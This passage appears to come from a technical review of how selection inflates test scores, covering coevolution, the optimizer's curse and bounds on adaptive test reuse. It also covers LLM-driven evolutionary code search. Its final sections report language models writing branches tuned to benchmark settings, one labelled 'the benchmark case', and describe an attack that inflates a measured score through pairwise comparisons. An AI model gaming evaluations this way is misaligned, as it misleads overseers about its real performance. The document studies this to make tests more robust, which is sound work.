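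This is a reason for caution about the rest of the evidence. An experimenter who changes the test each generation but keeps the computing budget fixed changes both the test and the length of the search, so better final results could come from a less exploitable test or from a longer search. Gonçalves and Silva measured the gap between performance on training examples and on unseen ones, which is a more direct measure of overfitting than the number of problems solved.

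Helmuth and Spector's result also leaves open the possibility that changing samples sometimes reduces overfitting. They evolved programs to solve exactly specified tasks, where a program that gets every training case right is often correct in general. Programs evolved to predict a drug's behaviour from noisy measurements have far more chance patterns to fit.

Down-sampling can lose useful programs. With a 10 per cent sample, any given case has about a one in three chance of being absent for ten generations in a row. During that time, the only program that can solve it gets no credit for doing so and may die out. *Informed Down-Sampled Lexicase Selection* (Boldi and colleagues, 2024) reduces the problem by choosing cases that different programs pass, instead of several that measure the same thing.

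No method of sampling can improve the checks themselves. Random subsets of GenProg's faulty libtiff scripts, for example, would still have accepted broken patches.

### Hillis's evolving test cases

A random sample of test cases becomes less useful as candidates improve, because most of the cases become too easy. Danny Hillis, a computer designer, dealt with this in 1990 by letting the test cases evolve too. The task was to design a sorting network, a fixed list of instructions of the form "compare the numbers in these two positions and swap them if they are in the wrong order". A good network sorts any list with as few comparisons as possible. For lists of 16 numbers, the best known design, found by Milton Green in 1969, had 60 comparisons.

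To prove that such a network is correct, it is enough to check all 65,536 lists of 16 zeros and ones. But a network that fails on only ten of these lists would pass a test of 15 random ones 99.8 per cent of the time, so selection would rarely favour a perfect network over it.

Hillis therefore evolved a second population, whose members were small groups of lists. A network scored well if it sorted the lists it was given, and a group of lists scored well if the network failed to sort them. Hillis called the groups of lists parasites and the networks their hosts. When many networks had the same weakness, lists that exposed it multiplied, and networks with that weakness then scored worse.

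The best network Hillis evolved had 65 comparisons without parasites and 61 with them, one more than Green's. These are the best results, not averages over matched sets of runs, so they show that evolving tests can help but not how much they usually help. Hillis also seeded the population with the first 32 comparisons of the known design, which gave it a good start.

Evolving tests work against overfitting to particular cases, since a memorised case soon stops appearing, but they don't change the scoring rule. Sorting suited Hillis's experiment because every list can be sorted into one correct order, which a computer can check. If the tests had been questions, every candidate would have failed an unanswerable one, and it would have spread through the test population.

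### When opponents stop ranking the candidates

Coevolution can fail in ways that a fixed test cannot, such as cycling. In rock, paper, scissors, a population that meets mostly rock evolves towards paper, which then favours opponents that play scissors, which in turn favours rock. Every generation beats its current opponents, but nothing improves in the long run. This is a form of overfitting in which candidates adapt to their current opponents and lose what worked against earlier ones. A common remedy is to also test new candidates against a "hall of fame" of past opponents, which takes more computing.

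Another failure is disengagement, in which one population becomes so strong that all its members beat all their opponents. All candidates on the same side then get the same score, so selection has no effect and random mutations gradually undo the progress that both sides have made. The danger is greatest when one side has the easier task. *Caring versus Sharing*, by Cartlidge and Bullock, notes that it is easier at first to find a list that is hard to sort than a network that is hard to defeat.

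Cartlidge and Bullock's 2003 experiments used an artificial game in which real progress is easy to see. The candidates and the tests were each a population of 25 strings of 100 zeros and ones, and every string began as all zeros. In each contest, the string with more ones won. Every string met five random opponents, and the number it beat determined its chances of reproducing. To give the tests an advantage, the researchers made mutations produce a one three times out of four in the tests, compared with half the time in the candidates.

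In a typical run, the populations disengaged for 25 generations and later for another 250. During the second period, they drifted back towards the levels that mutation alone would produce, about 50 ones for the candidates and 75 for the tests, until they re-engaged by chance.

### Rewarding tests that sometimes lose

Cartlidge and Bullock's remedy was to make the tests less severe. In nature, a parasite that kills its host too quickly may not spread, which is why the common cold is mild. In their method, a test's fitness is

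f = 2x/λ − x²/λ²,

where x is the number of contests it wins as a fraction of the number won by the most successful test, and λ sets the severity. Fitness is highest when x equals λ.

| Wins relative to the most successful test (x) | Fitness, full severity (λ = 1) | Fitness, moderate severity (λ = 0.75) | Fitness, low severity (λ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
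| 0.75 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.00 |

At full severity, the test that defeats the most candidates has the highest fitness. At moderate severity, the fittest test is one that defeats three quarters as many candidates as the most successful test does. At low severity, the most successful test has zero fitness. The surviving tests therefore tend to be ones that some candidates pass and others fail, which is necessary for ranking them.

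The formula is better at preventing disengagement than at ending it. Once every test beats every candidate, x is 1 for every test, so all the tests have the same fitness whatever the value of λ.

Cartlidge and Bullock repeated the run above with the same random numbers but switched to moderate severity at generation 250. The two runs were identical up to that point, so the switch caused any later difference. The long disengagement seen in the first run did not happen. With moderate severity from the start, the populations stayed engaged throughout, and both sides reached higher levels than under full severity.

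Cartlidge and Bullock had found the same effect a year earlier, in *Learning lessons from the common cold*, with a different kind of advantage. They gave each test two or three strings, and a position counted as a one if any of the test's strings had a one there. With random strings, a test averages 75 or 87.5 ones, against 50 for a candidate. Under full severity, runs with three-string tests disengaged almost at once and never re-engaged. When tests earned the most reward for being beaten a quarter of the time, every run stayed engaged. The researchers also evolved sorting networks, the problem Hillis had studied, and their results suggested that lower severity can help there too.

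These games show the direction of the effect clearly, but not its size. Both papers show typical runs instead of totals, and the 2002 paper states that its graphs were picked by hand as representative. The 2003 results also depend on the set-up, since larger populations and more opponents per contest make disengagement less likely by themselves.

### Generalists, specialists and the cost of easier tests

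In a second game, Cartlidge and Bullock compared lower severity with resource sharing, an older way to keep a population varied. Under resource sharing, all the candidates that beat an opponent divide one point between them, so a candidate scores more by beating opponents that few others can. The game had two halves, one about matching an opponent's ones and the other about matching its zeros, and the opponent's string determined which half was more likely. A candidate could specialise in one half or learn to cope with both.

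| | Without resource sharing | With resource sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Full severity | Candidates cycled between the two specialisms, with occasional disengagement | Candidates split into two groups of specialists |
| Low severity | Candidates became generalists | Candidates split into specialists at first, then became generalists |

*Typical runs, with populations of 50.*

With resource sharing alone, the candidates as a group won about half their contests, and their scores looked stable. But each individual was helpless against opponents that played the other half of the game. A designer who looked only at the population's average would not have noticed this weakness, and would have had to choose one of these specialists as the final product.

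Low severity produced generalists because opponents that sometimes lost had more offspring than opponents that never lost, which eased the pressure on candidates to perfect one half of the game. Opponents that leaned too far towards ones or zeros soon lost to the generalists, and this kept the opponents from simply becoming easy.

The drawback is that candidates no longer face the hardest available tests. Cartlidge and Bullock found that, as severity falls, the two populations tend to stay well matched but settle below the best possible level. Reaching the optimum then requires stronger selection, which brings back the risk of disengagement. They concluded that severity should change throughout a run, but in 2003 they had no successful way to adjust it automatically. *Dynamically adapting parasite virulence to combat coevolutionary disengagement* addresses that problem.

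## Theory: how far selection can inflate a score

Few of the experiments measured how far selection inflates a score, but statistical theory can estimate it. The simplest case is a choice among several candidates whose scores depend partly on luck, with no evolution involved.

### The best of 25 equal candidates

Suppose a laboratory trains 25 equally good models. Each would answer 80 per cent of questions correctly if the supply of questions were endless, but the laboratory tests them on 500. By chance, a model will get a few more or a few fewer right than its ability warrants. The typical size of this luck, the standard error, is

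√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) = 0.018,

or 1.8 percentage points. The laboratory keeps the model with the highest score. On average, the highest of n draws from a normal distribution lies above the mean by about

(0.2069 × ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴

standard deviations, a formula from *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*. For 25 models this is 1.96, so the winner's score will be about 1.96 × 1.8 = 3.5 points too high. The laboratory sees 83.5 per cent and gets a model that is right 80 per cent of the time.

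| Candidates tested | Winner's luck, in standard errors | Overstatement with 500 questions | Overstatement with 5,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.8 points | 0.9 points |
| 25 | 1.96 | 3.5 points | 1.1 points |
| 100 | 2.50 | 4.5 points | 1.4 points |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 5.8 points | 1.8 points |
| 1,000,000 | 4.87 | 8.7 points | 2.8 points |

*Averages for equally good candidates with independent errors and a true accuracy of 80 per cent.*

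*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described this effect for managers who choose projects by their estimated value. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that doesn't assume a normal distribution. Call the top scorer W and the truly best candidate T. W scored at least as high as T, but its true ability is no higher than T's. W's error, meaning its score minus its ability, is therefore at least as large as T's. Nobody picked T for its score, so T's error averages zero, and W's error averages zero or more.

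Choosing a winner on a fixed test is a mild form of overfitting, even though none of the 25 models adapted to anything. Some of the winner's luck lies in which questions the laboratory happened to ask, so its successors can inherit that luck. If the winner takes the same 500 questions again and gives the same answers, it scores 83.5 per cent again, and a slightly altered copy will keep most of the advantage. The excess disappears only when the questions change.

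### When the candidates differ

Selection inflates the winner's score most when the candidates are equally good. Smith and Winkler also considered three options whose true values are evenly spaced. When neighbouring options differ by one standard error, the winner's estimate is too high by 0.54 standard errors, compared with 0.85 for three equal options. When they differ by two, the overstatement is 0.21. The top scorer is truly the best option 73 per cent of the time at the first spacing and 92 per cent at the second. The original article gave the two overstatements as 0.22 and 0.05, but a reader noticed a mistake in the simulation, and Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction.

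Shared errors also reduce the effect. Models tested on the same questions tend to fail the same ones, and a test that is unusually easy for all of them raises every score without changing which model ranks first. If the errors in any two candidates' scores have a correlation of 0.75, the expected overstatement halves, from 3.5 points to about 1.8.

*Valuing Winners* (2026) points out that picking the option with the highest estimate, even when that estimate is inflated, can work well for someone who only wants the best option, because they care about the true outcomes and not the estimates. The inflation does harm when people use the score to decide whether the winner is good enough or whether a change was an improvement.

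Hu and Tang (2026) work out a case of the second kind in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. Suppose a change lowers true accuracy by one standard error. The test will still show an improvement about 16 per cent of the time. In those cases chance adds an average of 1.53 standard errors to the measured result, so the harmful change looks like a gain of about half a standard error. If most proposed changes are harmful, a system that keeps whatever scores better will accumulate quite a few harmful ones.

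### Correlated response

A score can differ from the goal because of luck, or because the test measures something slightly different from what the designer wants. Animal breeders have long had a formula for the second case. Breeding for one trait usually changes others that share some of its genes, which breeders call a correlated response.

Let ρ (rho) be the correlation between the score and the goal across the population. Let i be how far selection raises the average score, in standard deviations. If the two are jointly normal, selection raises the goal on average by

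ρ × i

of the goal's own standard deviations. This follows because, in a joint normal distribution, the average goal at each score lies on a straight line with slope ρ. With a correlation of 0.6, candidates that score two standard deviations above average are on average 1.2 above average on the goal. The straight line is all that the formula really needs.

Picking the best of 25 raises the score by 1.96 standard deviations. With ρ = 0.6, it raises the goal by 1.18, which leaves a gap of 0.78. Picking the best of 1,000 raises the score by 3.24 and the goal by 1.94, which widens the gap to 1.30. Harder selection still raises the goal, but the score overstates the improvement by more. If a population gained one standard deviation in score per generation for 20 generations and nothing else changed, the score would rise by 20 and the goal by 12, a gap of 8.

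Selection usually weakens the correlation among the survivors because it narrows the range of scores. If ρ is 0.6 in the whole population, it is only about 0.3 among the top tenth. A test that separates strong candidates from weak ones well can therefore rank the survivors poorly. Mutation restores some of the variation, but the correlation may be different among the new variants.

Breeders also discount for the part of an advantage that isn't inherited. Their equation is R = h² × S, where S is the selected parents' lead over the average, R is the gain in the next generation, and h² (heritability) is the share of the variation that offspring inherit. Hu and Tang use the same equation for luck in a test. If s is the spread of true ability among the candidates and e is the standard error of the test, then

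h² = s² / (s² + e²).

Suppose the true accuracies of the 25 models have a standard deviation of 1.8 points, equal to the standard error. Then h² is one half. The winner will score about 85.0 per cent, five points above the average, but only half of that lead reflects true accuracy, so its expected true accuracy is 82.5 per cent. Smith and Winkler correct for the optimizer's curse in the same way, by combining each noisy estimate with a prior expectation, which pulls the highest estimates down.

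Hu and Tang checked the equation on Qwen language models that rewrote their own instructions. In each generation the model produced four rewrites, and they scored each one on 600 held-out items and on a smaller selection test. With 16 items in the selection test, the winner's real lead over the average of its generation was between 1 and 51 per cent of its measured lead. The normal formula predicted this percentage to within about 6 points on average, but its predictions were too high when a few rewrites were catastrophically bad. Such failures increase s, and therefore h², without helping the test distinguish the good rewrites from each other. Predictions based on the actual distribution of effects were off by about 3 points.

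### When rare variants fill the top of the range

A more serious failure happens among the highest scores. Suppose 999 candidates in 1,000 follow the normal formula with ρ = 0.6. The other one has found a scoring exploit that puts its score five standard deviations above average, but its performance on the goal is average.

| Candidates tested | Chance that an exploit is among them | Winner's average score | Winner's average on the goal | Goal predicted by the formula |
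|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.57 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| 25 | 2% | 2.04 | 1.15 | 1.18 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.75 | 1.36 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 4.35 | 0.72 | 1.94 |
| 10,000 | Nearly 100% | 5.00 | 0.00 | 2.31 |

*Invented example. Scores and goals are in standard deviations above the average candidate.*

A wider search gives a better winner up to about 150 candidates. Beyond that, the winner gets worse while its score keeps rising, because it is increasingly likely to be an exploit. The exploits barely affect the overall correlation, which is still 0.59. A designer who examined 200 random candidates to check the test's validity would have an 82 per cent chance of seeing no exploit, and in that case would conclude that the test worked well.

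*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) proves that this can happen even without noise. In its example, a predictive model is accurate on past data, yet the treatment it ranks highest has a true value of zero and a predicted value comparable to what the best treatment would achieve. Optimising moves the choice to a region where the model is much less accurate, so good average accuracy on past data gives no protection.

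The formula is therefore most reliable for mild selection among ordinary candidates and least reliable when a search is large enough to reach variants that no validation study has included.

### Reusing one test

In the examples so far, the candidates existed before the test. Evolution makes each new generation from the previous winners, so later candidates depend on earlier test results. Statisticians call the study of this problem adaptive data analysis.

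*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how quickly repeated submissions can inflate a score. In a machine learning competition, entrants submit predicted labels for a set of test items, and the organiser shows each entrant a score. Suppose an entrant submits many sets of random yes-or-no answers. About half of them will score slightly above 50 per cent. The entrant keeps only those and combines them by majority vote into a final submission.

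With 4,000 test labels, the best single submission out of 500 would score about 52.4 per cent, while the majority vote would score about 58 per cent by a rough calculation. Each of the roughly 250 surviving submissions contains a little accidental information about the labels, and the vote combines it. The final submission would still be right half the time on new items. The inflation grows with the square root of the number of tries when the results are combined, but only with the square root of the logarithm of that number when one winner is picked. Recombination in genetic programming also joins pieces of successful candidates, though far less efficiently.

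### A bound from the amount of feedback

A limit on this inflation follows from how much the test results reveal. Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, gives it in a compact form. A test has N cases, drawn independently from some source, and each case gives a score within a range of width B, such as 0 to 100 points. The process that produces the candidates, whether mutation or a language model, learns about the cases only through k bits of feedback, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Then, with probability at least 1 − β, no candidate in the whole run has a measured score that exceeds its true average by more than

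r = B × √( ((k + 1) × ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / (2N) ).

The true average here means the average over every case that the source could supply.

For example, a program might run 20 rounds, each time testing 8 variants on the same 500 cases and reporting only which one won. Naming one of 8 takes 3 bits, so k = 60. With β = 0.05, the two terms in the bracket are 61 × 0.693 = 42.3 and ln 20 = 3.0. Dividing their sum by 1,000 and taking the square root gives 0.21, so r is about 0.21B, or 21 points on a 100-point scale.

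The proof treats everything about the run, including any random numbers it will use, as fixed except the test cases. The candidates in each round then depend only on the earlier winners, so one could draw a tree of every possible history before anyone chose the cases. With 8 possible winners in each of 20 rounds, the tree contains about 1.3 × 10¹⁸ candidates, which is less than 2⁶¹. Because each candidate is fixed in advance, a standard inequality shows that the chance of a particular one scoring at least r too high is at most e^(−2Nr²/B²). The formula sets r so that 2⁶¹ times this bound is 5 per cent.

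The result is an upper bound, not a forecast. It accounts for chance errors in the scores of more than a quintillion possible candidates, although the run tests only 160. If those 160 were models made before any testing, each with a true accuracy of 80 per cent, the winner's score would be about 4.8 points too high.

The bound depends heavily on the amount of feedback. If the program also reports the exact score of every variant out of 500, each score carries almost 9 bits, and the total for 160 variants is about 1,435. Then r is 1.0B, the full range of the scale, and the bound guarantees nothing. Gallego's own tests used only three settings per task and returned detailed timings after every round, which makes r 14.9B after ten rounds. To guarantee the score to within a tenth of the range, Gallego would have needed about 67,000 settings, or about 530 if each round had returned only one bit.

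The bound is the same whether or not anyone can read the test. Ahmed's team found that a hidden test could still guide a model's revisions through its pass-or-fail results, each of which was one bit.

### How much inflation real loops show

Hu and Tang's main experiment illustrates how loose the bound can be. After committing their hypotheses to writing, they ran the self-rewriting loop for 20 generations in four settings, with eight repeats of each. The failure examples shown to the model came from a separate pool, so the selection test provided only the information about which of the four rewrites, if any, won each generation. With five possible results per generation, this comes to about 46 bits over 20 generations.

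With 256 test items, r is 0.26B, or 26 points. The final scores were 1 to 5 points above held-out accuracy. With 16 items, r is larger than the whole scale, and the actual gap was 13 to 20 points. A current model that started from a competent instruction showed a similar pattern. With 16 items, the scores in its loops rose by 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, while held-out accuracy fell by 2.2 points on one and did not change on the other.

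The inflation may be moderate partly because a lucky incumbent has an inflated score, which a newcomer has to beat to replace it. With 16 items, changes that the loop accepted in its first generation overstated their gains by 9.1 points on average, close to the 9.0 that theory predicts for a fresh test. Later changes, which replaced an incumbent that had already won by selection, overstated their gains by 5.2 points, whereas the fresh-test theory predicts 9.7. Hu and Tang call this possible mechanism lock-in, but they did not isolate it experimentally.

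Reducing the inflation did not always improve the result. For the smaller Qwen model, the larger test raised the held-out gain from 13.7 to 24.2 points on a question-classification task, but it made no clear difference on school mathematics, where no version of the loop gained much.

### An attack that needs one bit at a time

Gallego also describes an attack that inflates the score in proportion to √(k/N), the same rate as the bound, so no proof could improve the bound by much in general.

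Suppose an exam has 48 questions drawn at random from 12 equally common subjects. By chance, it might contain six questions on chemistry and two on history. An attacker can build candidates that answer correctly in some chosen subjects and wrongly in the others. The attacker doesn't know what is on the exam, but can learn which of two candidates scored higher.

The attacker first compares a candidate that is good at chemistry and bad at history with a reference candidate that gets half marks in everything. If the chemistry candidate wins, the exam paper has more chemistry than history. Five more comparisons show which subject is more common in each of the other pairs. The attacker then builds a final candidate that is good at the more common subject in each pair and bad at the other.

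This candidate's true score is exactly 50 per cent, because every subject it gets right balances one that it gets wrong. Its measured score averages at least 53 per cent by Gallego's theorem, and about 64 in simulation. In general, with m equally common groups of cases and an advantage or handicap of σ on each, the attack adds on average at least

(σ/8) × √(m/N),

as long as m is no more than a quarter of N. Gallego checked the proofs by computer in the proof language Lean, taking two classical inequalities as given.

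The attack works only if candidates can treat different test cases differently. Programs can do this with a conditional statement, as GenProg's median patch did. The vacuum cleaner in the opening example can't, because its genome has only three numbers and each affects its behaviour in every room. For such candidates, the inflation may stay far below the bound however long the run lasts.

Real selection will usually inflate a score less efficiently than the attack, because it doesn't make carefully planned comparisons with a fixed reference, but it can do so without an attacker. In Gallego's experiments, language models wrote branches for the measured settings although nobody had told them to game the test.

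### Test settings too numerous to name

A branch specific to one setting helps only when that setting comes up. Gallego uses this to prove a converse, which gives a way to design tests that are harder to exploit with such branches.

One of Gallego's examples is a cryptographic program that takes a number called a modulus. Published standards use only a handful of moduli, so a program can contain a specially tuned branch for each, and holding one out of the test proves little. The test designer could instead draw the input's size from 100,000 possible values. A program with 128 branches would then cover only about 0.1 per cent of them.

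Suppose a program can name at most L settings, and no setting has a probability above p. The average inflation is then at most

2σL × √(p/N).

With 128 names, 100,000 equally likely settings and a test of 2,048 cases, this is 0.018σ. If the program could instead sort the cases into 128 nameable groups, the attack would gain at least 0.031σ on average, and in simulation it gained about 0.14σ.

The calculation assumes that the list of names is fixed before anyone draws the test settings, so the settings have to be secret as well as numerous. If the program's author read the 2,048 settings and wrote branches for 128 of them, the program could gain about 0.06σ, more than three times the limit.

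Secrecy does not prevent every kind of overfitting. A program can respond to a range of settings, such as all inputs below a certain size, instead of naming each one. In a simulation with 25,600 equally likely settings, an attack that grouped settings into ranges inflated the score more than 40 times as much as one that named them singly. A strategy can also fit the general statistics of the data without any branch, as Jakobi's light-seeking robot did with the noise in its simulator. To reveal this kind of overfitting, a test has to change the statistics as well as the individual cases.

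### Limiting what a test gives away

Since r grows with k, an organiser can reuse a test for longer by returning less information. Blum and Hardt's Ladder does this for competitions. It shows an entrant a new score only if the new submission beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score.

If the first score is 80 per cent and the margin is 2 points, the displayed score can rise at most ten times, however many submissions follow. In the run with 160 variants, recording which variants raised the score, and to what, takes roughly 100 bits instead of 1,435, which reduces r from 1.0B to 0.27B. More generally, the worst possible error on a leaderboard that shows every score grows with the square root of the number of submissions, while the Ladder's grows only with the cube root of the logarithm of that number.

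The margin is hard to choose in advance, so Blum and Hardt also give a version of the Ladder that sets it automatically to one standard error of the difference between the two submissions. When they tried their majority-vote attack on 4,000 labels, the ordinary leaderboard quickly became inaccurate, but the Ladder's error was no larger than one would expect from the luckiest of that many random guesses. However, *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports that a different, step-by-step attack still causes some overfitting, and that a variant of the Ladder that resamples the data resists it better.

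Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 submissions by 200 teams in a real competition. The Ladder's ranking was almost the same as the original, and there had been little overfitting to prevent. They suggest this is because entrants who only want to know whether a submission is well above their previous best are in effect using the Ladder already. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) uses the term "leaderboard principle" for the assumption that this is all researchers care about.

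An evolutionary loop could follow a similar rule by replacing a parent only when its offspring is clearly better. But a strict rule discards small real improvements along with lucky results, because the two often look the same. When Hu and Tang accepted a rewrite only if it passed a standard significance test, the final held-out gains on the question-classification task were 7.4 and 12.3 points lower than when the loop accepted any apparent improvement.

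Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) propose a more general method, the reusable holdout, in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They demonstrate the problem it addresses with a simulation. An analyst has 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so there is nothing to learn. The analyst picks 500 attributes that correlate with the label in the same direction in both sets and combines them into a classifier. Its accuracy on the holdout set is over 63 per cent, although no classifier can be expected to exceed 50 per cent on new data.

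Under their method, the analyst can do anything with the training data but can reach the holdout data only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. For each question, such as how accurate a classifier is, the algorithm compares the answers from the two sets:

- If they differ by less than a threshold, the analyst gets the training answer and learns only that the two roughly agree.
- If they differ by more, the analyst gets the holdout answer with some random noise added, and the algorithm deducts one from a fixed budget.

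When the budget runs out, the algorithm stops answering. The random noise also makes the threshold uncertain, so the analyst can't work out the exact holdout answer by asking many similar questions. The number of safe questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, provided only a limited number of them reveal overfitting. In the simulation with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false 63 per cent result. Dwork and colleagues used less noise there than their proof requires, so the formal guarantee does not cover that run.

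The simplest protection is still a held-out test. Hu and Tang scored the first and last instructions from their 16-item loops on 64 held-out items. This removed the average bias from the reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. The remaining error is about as large as a typical gain, so measuring an improvement of a few points would take a few hundred held-out items.

### What the theory leaves out

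All of these results take the supply of candidates as given. The table of rare exploits assumes that one candidate in 1,000 has an exploit, but the theory can't provide that number, which depends on how mutation works and what a few mutations can produce from the existing candidates. GenProg could pass a weak test by deleting a statement, while other systems might need a dozen coordinated changes. The feedback bound doesn't need the number because it allows for every candidate that could arise, however unlikely, which is partly why it is so loose. But k doesn't include information that comes from outside the test. A language model that saw the test cases in its training data could overfit them before the first round, and the bound would not apply because the candidates would no longer be independent of the cases.

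The theorems about reusing a test also don't cover test recognition or scoring exploits. Like a held-out test, they compare the measured score only with results on more cases from the same source, so the vacuum cleaner that responded to chalk would show almost no inflation. The theorems assume that a candidate behaves the same way on a test case as it would on that case in use. If it doesn't, no amount of adding cases or restricting feedback will bring the score closer to performance outside the test.

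## Language models as the source of variation in evolutionary search

In the newest kind of evolutionary search, a language model writes the candidates. GenProg picked its changes at random, but a language model can use the program, the task and earlier scores to propose a change. This makes the search much more powerful, but it also gives the model information about what the test rewards.

### The loop

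The best-known system of this kind is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes it as a population of programs with two components acting on it. A language model takes some of the better programs and "mutates" them, and an evaluator, which the user normally supplies, serves as the fitness function. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives the steps for one application, a form of encryption that lets a computer work on data without decrypting them:

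1. A programmer supplies instructions, an example program and an evaluator.
2. The system draws programs and prompts from its stores and gives them to the language model, which writes a modification.
3. The system compiles the new code and scores it.
4. It ranks the results and returns only the best correct programs to the database.

The system may preserve some variety by evolving separate "islands" of programs, or by keeping the best program of each type, such as the best short one and the best long one.

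The main difference from older genetic programming is in the second step. In random mutation, a change is no more likely to occur because it would help. A language model's changes are directed, because the model can partly predict what will raise the score. A person who can find honest ways to raise a score can often find dishonest ones too, and the same may be true of a language model.

### Gallego's experiment

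Gallego, whose theorems on reused tests appeared above, tried a simple version of this loop on programs for graphics processors. The 22 tasks, 10 from scientific computing and 12 from cryptography, all used the programming language for Apple's graphics chips. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5.

Each run started from a correct but unoptimised program. In every round, the model read the task description, the best program so far and the results of its last attempt, then wrote a new version. The loop ran this version on a few settings, such as three sizes of input. The score was an average of its speeds, each as a fraction of the chip's maximum, and one wrong answer made it zero. The new version replaced the old one only if it scored higher. Each run lasted 10 to 15 rounds, and 65 runs finished.

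Gallego held out one setting per task and measured the final program on it after the run. The held-out setting might be a new size, a different prime number for the arithmetic, or input data with a different distribution.

In 53 of the runs, the final program was at least 5 per cent faster than the original on the tested settings. Of those 53 programs, 37 were also at least 5 per cent faster on the held-out setting, and the other 16 (30 per cent) were not. Some gained much more. One program by GPT-5.5 ran 46 times faster on the tested settings and 27 times faster on the held-out one, which used a different prime.

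| Why the gain failed to carry over | Cases | Example | Speed on tested settings | Speed on held-out setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The program favoured the tested settings | 9 | A step in a cryptographic proof | 8.14× | 0.90× |
| It gave wrong answers on untested settings | 2 | A product over a lookup table | 36.5× | Wrong |
| It fitted the statistics of the test data | 3 | Sorting points into buckets | 6.87× | 1.02× |
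| Harmless: the held-out setting left no room for a gain | 2 | A simulation of sound waves | 1.26× | 1.00× |

*Speeds relative to the starting program, from Gallego.*

The wrong answers came from code that never ran during the search. In the lookup example, Gemini wrote one section for the prime in the tests and another for a second prime, and a constant in the second section was off by 5 in about nine billion. In the bucket example, Gemini's method worked well when the points were spread evenly, but in the held-out data one bucket received about 38 per cent of the traffic, and everything else had to wait for it.

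### Eight times faster when d is 2

The first example in the table shows how a program becomes suited to the settings it is tested on. The task is one round of a protocol that a computer uses to prove it has added up a very long list correctly. The program multiplies d straight-line functions together and computes the product at the points 0, 1, 2 and so on up to d. It starts with each function's values at 0 and 1 and can extrapolate the others.

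Suppose d is 2. If the first line goes from 3 to 5, its next value is 7, and if the second goes from 2 to 4, its next value is 6. The three products are 3 × 2 = 6, 5 × 4 = 20 and 7 × 6 = 42. (The real numbers are huge, and the program keeps only remainders after division by a prime.)

The program takes d as an input, and d was 2 in every tested setting. In the fourth round, Opus 4.7 changed the program to do the three multiplications directly when d is 2 and otherwise use a general loop that handles any d. Opus described this as specialising "the d=2 fast path (the benchmark case)". The final program was 8.14 times as fast as the original on the tested settings. The held-out setting had d = 3 and a different prime, so the program used the general loop and ran at 0.90 times the original speed.

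This is mild overfitting. The answers for d = 3 are correct, and anyone who only needs d = 2 gets an eightfold gain. A human engineer might well write the same branch on purpose. Nothing about d = 2 marks it as a test, so this isn't test recognition. The result counts as a failure because the task called for code that works generally, and the score did not show that the general route had become slower.

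### How serious the failures were

The 30 per cent figure covers failures of very different severity. Of the 16 programs, two gave wrong answers on the held-out setting, four ran at about the original speed, and eight ran at 88 to 97 per cent of it. The other two were far slower. A Fourier transform by GPT-5.5 fell back on a very slow method at untested sizes and ran at 0.23 times the original speed, and a multiplication routine by Opus ran at 0.34 times.

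Every result comes from one Apple M1 Pro chip, with one run for each model and task. Treating the runs as independent, the true failure rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 20 and 44 per cent. Gallego repeated three of the Opus runs. The proof program again ran faster on the tested settings (5.3 times the original speed) and slower on the held-out one (0.89 times). This time it had no branch for d = 2, but Opus had tuned the arithmetic only for the tested prime. The multiplication routine did not improve this time, because every new version was slower than the original. The third program's gain carried over to the held-out test, as it had the first time.

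A language model, Claude Fable 5, sorted the failures into types. Gallego required it to cite specific code for each verdict and then reviewed the results. A second language model, which was not shown these verdicts, agreed on 15 of 21 programs. The count of 16 doesn't depend on either model's verdicts, since it comes from timings and correctness checks, but the split between the types is less certain.

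### Removing the leaked settings

Three of the cryptography task descriptions mentioned the held-out setting by mistake. In four runs, the final program contained code written specifically for that setting, and these four programs passed the held-out test easily. They are counted among the 37 successes, so the 30 per cent excludes some programs that might have failed if the setting had been properly hidden.

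Gallego then reran the three tasks with all three models, once with the leaked details in the description and once without. With the leak, four of the nine final programs had a section specifically for the held-out setting. The same four pairings of model and task produced no such section without the leak, which is good evidence that the leak caused them. One other program had such a section without the leak because the held-out setting was a standard size that GPT-5.5 could guess, but GPT-5.5 tuned that program for every size and the gain was real.

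The evidence that the leak inflated held-out results is weaker. Gallego points to GPT-5.5 on one task, where the held-out speed fell from 2.31 times the original with the leak to 0.68 times without it. But the other two models improved on the same task without the leak, although neither had used it. Gemini rose from 0.54 to 2.17, and Opus went from wrong answers to 2.29. With one run per condition, swings of that size could be luck. Overall, seven of the nine programs passed with the leak and eight without it.

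### Did selection alone do this?

Gallego concludes that "selection pressure alone produces the gaming, without requiring intent". Part of this is clearly right, since nobody told the models to game the test and the loop kept the programs that did.

But the loop did very little selecting. It compared only 10 to 15 versions per run, one at a time, and a model wrote the whole branch for d = 2 in a single step. Random mutation would need an enormous number of attempts to produce that branch. The models also had information about the test, because the prompt stated the scoring rule and the feedback listed the speed at each tested setting. GPT-5.5 explained one of its branches by writing that "the benchmark sizes are already known". A model's stated reasons can be incomplete, but here the code matches the explanation.

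The experiment also had no control without selection. Such a control would give the models the same prompts and feedback but carry forward a randomly chosen correct version each round. If just as many of its final programs favoured the tested settings, selection would have contributed little. Gallego released every candidate, so an easier check is already possible: counting how many of the rejected versions contained the same kind of branch.

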